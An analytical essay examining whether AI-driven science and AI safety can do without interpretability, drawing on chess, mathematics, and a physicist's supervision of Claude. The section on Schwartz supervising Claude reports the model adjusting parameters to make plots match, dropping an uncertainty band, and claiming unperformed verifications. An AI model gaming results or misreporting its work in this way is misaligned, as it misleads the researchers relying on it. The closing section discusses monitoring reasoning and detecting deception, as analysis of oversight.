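Golubeva's reply works well against the lion analogy, because developers train language models to give answers that people find useful, whereas nobody bred lions to talk to us. It is weaker against the cat analogy, because engineers can improve a machine's explanations but not people's capacity to understand them. She acknowledges that machines have limits but doesn't discuss the limits of their human audience.

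Schwartz used the cat comparison again in March 2026, in the talk at the American Physical Society's Global Physics Summit where he repeated his tenfold growth figure. Chua (2026) reports in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* that Schwartz suggested humans may be unable to understand a theory of everything, a single theory of all the forces of nature, just as cats will never understand chess. He pointed out that machines can visualize higher-dimensional spaces, hold more information in memory and process more complex equations. But physicists already use computers to make up for their own weaknesses in all three, and they still understand many of the results.

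The next speaker, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, spoke in a personal capacity and disagreed strongly. He said that asking questions is the essence of good physics and so far entirely a human job. He also argued that language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, while physicists do their best work when they depart from it. But his argument is about who will make discoveries, and a person could ask an excellent question and be unable to understand the answer. The human advantage may also be temporary, since Ginsberg and Schwartz each predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within a decade.

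### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Humans, unlike cats, can understand chess, but they play it far worse than machines, so the game is a useful test of whether a weaker mind can learn from a stronger one. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues took ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. One of the researchers was Been Kim, whose work Golubeva had recommended in her rebuttal.

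AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rated lower, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger in the preferred one at every step. Each such pattern was a candidate concept. They then applied two filters:

1. **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves had to improve on unseen positions after training on examples of the concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
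2. **Novelty.** Patterns from AlphaZero's own games had to describe the concept better than patterns from human games did. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, which came with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

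| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, and later gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight to gain a long-term advantage. Human players know each of these ideas separately but would rarely combine them in such a position. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

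Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so part of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. The reported standard error of the average gain, 0.12 puzzles per concept, also looks too small. With changes this varied, it should be at least 0.3, though a gain of 0.85 could still be significant. Since the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed both filters, the results don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

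Other chess research gives some support to both sides. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in the network, although it was trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that drive its performance. That looks like Schwartz's "qualitatively different way of understanding". But a search for existing human concepts can't show whether people could learn new ones, and Schut and colleagues found their teachable concepts in AlphaZero's late layers.

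### A counterexample that people could absorb

Mathematics offers better tests, because AI systems have now found results that no human had found. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two sufficiently close points to the same place. According to the conjecture, such a map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

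Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed with a proof checker that this is false in three dimensions. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced the counterexample on 20 July 2026 and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to it:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

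The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A student who knows calculus can check this by hand, but the check doesn't show why the formula works. The determinant could have had more than a thousand non-constant terms, but they all cancel.

Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, and Terence Tao wrote out a version the day after the announcement, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could be the root of the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if you know which pair you started with and the cubic changes only slightly, you can still tell which root belongs to the linear polynomial, provided that it was separate from the other two. You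 can therefore undo the multiplication locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

The multiplication involves more than three dimensions, so one still has to find a three-dimensional part of it whose inputs are equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one choice works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Apart from that step, this is understanding in de Regt and Dieks's sense, since a reader can now see, without computing anything, why three points end up in the same place. Mathematicians reached this understanding without knowing how Fable had found the formula. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations, so AI also helped with the explanation.

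### A proof that nobody yet understands

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies strict limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and there was no paper for humans to read.

Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) explains that users also run independently written checkers, in case one has a bug that the others don't. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed, that a second kernel gave the same result, and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

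Mathematicians thus know that the proof is correct, but they don't yet understand it. Alpöge himself has said that he hasn't mastered much of the mathematics in it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the proof as the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results and expected digestion to take some time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

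They do understand the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate is an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. If the hypothesis were false, these sums would have to exceed the bound somewhere, and a known symmetry completes the argument. Proving the estimate takes extremely long chains of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page account for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but the draft reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses without proving them.

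The most obvious obstacle at first was the proof's length. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts a written version at about 60,000 pages. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. They also released a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, volunteers had removed only about 8% by deleting unused code. Jay also reports that the final argument took up 6.6% of the original, and that the rest built the tools it needed, many of them established theories missing from Lean's library.

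So far, this looks more like a long and difficult proof than one beyond human capacity. Its tools come from human mathematics, and people are already explaining parts of it. Two weeks is also very little time. Mathematicians took about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The new proof would be good evidence for Schwartz's view if, after many years and with AI's help, specialists could check every part but still couldn't use its method on a related problem. Even then, they might not have found the right explanation yet.

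### Why physics is different

The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and Lean's library already contained that statement, so mathematicians could be sure what the code proved without understanding the proof. They have no such assurance about a new theory of physics, because a proof checker can confirm that a prediction follows from the theory's equations but not that the equations describe nature correctly.

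Physicists need experiments for that. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, gives this as one reason physics may not follow the same path as mathematics. Another is that the biggest questions in physics are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help. Experts had already chosen and answered the questions in *TheoPhysEval*, by contrast.

A theory of everything would have to include quantum gravity, which is especially hard to test because physicists expect its effects to become strong at energies of around 10¹⁹ GeV, roughly a thousand trillion times what the LHC can reach. If a machine's theory made other predictions they could test, the machine could specify what to measure, and repeated successes might persuade them to trust a theory they didn't understand. Without such predictions, they would have to judge the theory by how well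 it explained what they already knew, and they could hardly do that unless they understood a good part of it.

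## Whether science and AI safety can do without interpretability

Quantum gravity is an extreme case because most scientific predictions are much easier to test. Schwartz concludes that scientists can use these predictions without understanding the AI that made them. He ends the essay by comparing machines to athletes and artists, whom we can admire for doing what we can't.

### Trusting a good record

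Schwartz gives this conclusion little support, but there is a decent case for it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They trusted it because it had helped earlier patients. A network that has correctly classified millions of test jets might seem to deserve the same kind of trust.

Others have taken similar positions. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argued that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an AI system, and that people should study how the system behaves when they run it. It is easy to accept that interpretability is not sufficient, since someone might understand a model perfectly and see that it is unreliable. David Sutherland argued in *Physics World* in July 2026 that reproducibility matters more than interpretability.

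Admiration is a weaker reason. You can admire a chess program's move without relying on it, but a physicist who designs an experiment around an AI's result is relying on that result. Schwartz also looks forward to seeing the quality of AI research "advance beyond my cognitive horizon". He would need some way to tell good research from bad once he could no longer follow it, and he doesn't suggest one.

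### The X-ray markers

The essay drew at least one direct reply, a rebuttal that Golubeva hadn't originally meant to publish. She wrote that she "maximally" disagreed with Schwartz, and that she had entered AI research because of its lack of interpretability. She mainly criticizes him for considering what AI might achieve in physics while ignoring how people already use it, for example in healthcare.

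Her example is a model that classifies X-ray images. It worked as intended on images from the lab that supplied its training data but did poorly on images from another lab. An ablation study, in which researchers remove things and see how the output changes, showed that the model relied largely on lab markers at the image margins. Even after researchers corrected this, the model's performance varied strongly with image size and resolution, the imaging device, and the patient's age and ethnicity.

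Golubeva doesn't explain why the markers were informative, but lab A, for example, may have used a particular marker on a ward with sicker patients, so that a model could score well by recognising the marker. More tests on lab A's images wouldn't expose the problem, because those images would have the same markers. Doctors can expect aspirin to keep working on new patients because their bodies work in much the same way as those of earlier patients. But they can rely on the X-ray model's past results only for new images that resemble the old ones in the features the model uses, and if they don't know those features, they can't easily tell which images these are.

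This is a strong argument against relying on a record alone, but a weaker one for looking inside the network. Tests on lab B's images revealed the failure, and an ablation study, in which researchers cover parts of an image, only requires running the model. Shen could accept all of this. Still, anyone who learns that a model relies on lab markers has learned something about how it arrives at its output, which is a small piece of interpretability. Schwartz writes as if an explanation has to account for all of a network's performance. A doctor deciding whether to use the model in a new hospital needs much less than that, and one sentence was enough to explain why the model failed at lab B.

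The example also casts doubt on his view that the key to a network's power is the part of its performance that human concepts can't explain. Some of the X-ray model's success at lab A came from the markers, and some of a jet tagger's success may similarly come from flaws in the simulator.

Golubeva thinks scientists who don't understand a model have two options. They can use it only where they can check its output against known answers, which is not enough because scientists are looking for new ones. Or they can use it without knowing its limits, which she considers unacceptable. But some new answers are easy to check even though they are hard to find. For example, nobody knew the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in advance, but a student can verify it by hand. Her argument therefore applies only where scientists have no such check. Schwartz's own later work includes one case with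 such a check and one without.

### Schwartz supervises Claude

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz guided Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics, which he describes in *Vibe physics* (2026). He allowed himself only text prompts, so he could not edit files or paste in his own calculations.

The calculation concerned the C-parameter, which describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. It is 0 when all the particles fly along a single line and 1 when they fly out evenly in all directions. Three particles can produce a value of at most 3/4, when they have equal energies and fly off at 120° to one another. Higher values need at least four particles. Just above 3/4, the usual approximation contains terms such as ln²(C − 3/4), which become infinite as C approaches 3/4. Physicists deal with this by resummation,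 adding up the largest such terms from every order of the approximation to get a finite total.

The resulting paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), credits Claude with all the calculations. Schwartz validated them and took full responsibility for the content. The work took 110 drafts and 50–60 hours of his time.

After three days, Claude had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft with equations and plots. Reading it closely, Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. For one plot, he had asked for a band showing three kinds of uncertainty. Claude left one out because it judged it too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz writes that it "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice", though he could observe only the alterations, not any hope. At one point, he asked Claude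 to look for errors and it found no more.

The most serious mistake was in the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed this at first because the formula looked natural. He doesn't say what made him suspicious, but he needed hours to confirm the mistake. He then told Claude to derive a new function for the jets from first principles. In the final paper, this function measures only the momentum perpendicular to the plane of the three jets, while the standard one measures a jet's total mass.

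An early plot showed excellent agreement between Claude's theory and a simulation, even though the central formula was still wrong. The final paper suggests one way such an error could stay hidden. The new jet function and the part of the formula that describes low-energy radiation both contribute terms proportional to ln 3. These terms cancel in one of the coefficients that Schwartz compared with simulation, so a calculation that left out both would still pass that test.

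Schwartz also used OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini to check the calculations. The models caught some of one another's errors, but in a few places all three missed the same terms. Their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent physicists would have been, probably because the models had learned from largely the same texts.

Schwartz did all this without understanding how Claude works inside. He learned some of its habits, such as saying it had verified something when it hadn't, by watching its behaviour, as Shen recommends. The experiment therefore supports the narrow claim that scientists can do without interpretability, but not the broader claim that they can do without understanding the results. Schwartz deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and he found his expertise "essential for evaluating its accuracy".

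The experiment didn't test whether Schwartz could have checked a result that he couldn't have derived, but checking did take far less work than deriving. He estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI, or roughly 520 to 870 hours at 40 hours a week, so supervising Claude took about a tenth of the time. Some of his checks also didn't require the full derivation, such as whether the formula gives the known answer in a simpler limit. But Schwartz, not Claude, knew which checks to run, and perhaps nobody would know for a result far beyond human physics.

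Newer models make fewer mistakes and may be better at choosing checks. In *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6 Astra's answers led experts to find errors in their own solutions. But the experts could recognise those errors once they looked for them, so this was also a case where people understood the physics.

### Checks that don't depend on the model

In October 2026, Schwartz released a toolkit of mathematical programs that a language model can run and extend. The model plans the calculation, but the programs compute every number, so the model's reliability matters much less. Schwartz (2026) writes in *BootLoops* that "no result rests on the model's judgment".

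The main application is to Feynman integrals, which physicists use to predict how particles scatter. Exact formulas for them are hard to find but easy to check. After the toolkit produces a candidate formula, a separate method computes the integral numerically at points not used in the derivation. Schwartz accepts the formula only if the two values differ by less than one part in 10³⁰ at every point. He and Claude obtained formulas for thirty integrals this way. Fifteen matched published results. The other fifteen appear to be new, and the numerical checks provide very strong evidence for them without a known answer to compare against, a possibility Golubeva overlooked.

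Schwartz puts the probability that two calculations agree to thirty digits by coincidence at about 10⁻³⁰. This doesn't cover shared mistakes, since two calculations that start from the same wrongly specified integral would agree on the wrong answer. The toolkit therefore checks each integral against the diagram it came from and compares results from programs that share no code. Schwartz also points out that numerical agreement, however close, is not a proof.

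He gives another example that bears on Sutherland's argument about reproducibility. Take the sequence

xₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/xₙ + 3000/(xₙxₙ₋₁), with x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −4.

The exact value of x₁₀₀ is about 6.000000016. A computer that keeps 16 digits at each step gives 100, and so does one that keeps 50. To see why, write the exact terms as

xₙ = (4·5ⁿ⁺¹ − 3·6ⁿ⁺¹)/(4·5ⁿ − 3·6ⁿ).

For large n, the powers of 6 dominate and xₙ approaches 6. But rounding introduces a tiny multiple of 100ⁿ, which grows about 17 times faster per step than 6ⁿ and eventually dominates.

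A scientist who repeated the calculation with three times as many digits would reproduce the same wrong answer. Reproducibility is much better evidence when it means that different methods agree. The toolkit can also track a bound on the rounding error through every step. At 16 and 50 digits the bound becomes infinite, so the user knows that none of the digits can be trusted. At 300 digits it guarantees the correct value.

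Schwartz intends the toolkit for people who may not fully understand how its programs work, but someone has to understand the checks. He warns, for example, that a bug could make a program skip part of a search and report that it had covered everything. He suggests planting known targets in the search to see whether the program finds them.

Even a perfect check of an answer's correctness doesn't show whether the answer matters. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped choosing problems himself and let Claude look for ones that suited it. Claude found uses for the same calculations in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. According to the summary at the top of the post, these connections were often "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable" at first, and Schwartz worked with experts to find questions that mattered in their fields.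 The experts needed to understand their subjects, but nothing in the summary suggests they needed to understand the model.

Both this post and *Vibe physics* appeared on the website of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which is a reason for caution about Schwartz's estimate that Claude made his research ten times faster. It is less of a reason to doubt his long list of Claude's errors, because that list doesn't flatter the company.

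His description of the 2022 essay has also become milder. In the essay, he predicted in a figure caption that hope of understanding AI would "exponentially fade". In *Vibe physics*, he writes that he had argued that transferring understanding between humans and AI "would become a fundamental challenge". People can overcome a challenge, and the new description leaves out the claim that they don't need to. But the new description is one sentence in a paragraph introducing himself, and he repeated the cat comparison in a talk the same month, so it is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

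### Detecting deception

Schwartz's essay doesn't discuss AI safety, and his argument applies poorly to it. A physics formula is right or wrong regardless of what produced it, so physicists can check the formula and ignore the machine. Safety researchers want to know about the machine itself, including what it will do in situations that nobody has tested. Good test results are less reassuring here, because a model that misbehaved only when nobody was testing it would still pass every test.

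Some of what interpretability researchers have found since 2022 agrees with Schwartz. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that complete accounts have proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues 2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Two leading teams therefore now give less priority to a full account, though this doesn't show that one is impossible.

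Lindsey also reports two cases closer to Schwartz's forecast, in which more capable models are harder to follow. Developers look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These cases are better evidence for Schwartz's view than the size comparison in his figure, though they come from only two companies and concern only written reasoning.

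Lindsey, however, draws the opposite practical conclusion from Schwartz: if written reasoning reveals less, researchers have more need to examine a model's internal activity. They also need to examine it after an incident, such as when an AI system attacks a real computer network or tries to cover up a forbidden action, because the explanation may depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

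One promising method translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. In 2022 Schwartz objected that people can only "reduce the machine's understanding to our language", and that this loses what makes the machine powerful. That loss is serious for someone who wants to learn new physics from the machine, but finding out whether a model is hiding an error from its user may require only a small part of what the network represents.

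Even a partial account has to be quite accurate, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions but also raises an alarm for 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones, miss the other five, and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The monitor would be useful for choosing which actions to inspect more closely, but a company could hardly block every action it flagged.

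The translation could also leave out the part that matters. Rai and Ganguly's six attention heads recovered most of a jet tagger's performance, but the rest could still make a large difference to how much background the tagger rejected. A text summary might likewise describe most of a model's reasoning correctly but omit the step in which the model decides to deceive someone. The gap Schwartz describes between what a network does and what people can explain would then be a safety problem, which is a reason to keep trying to narrow it.
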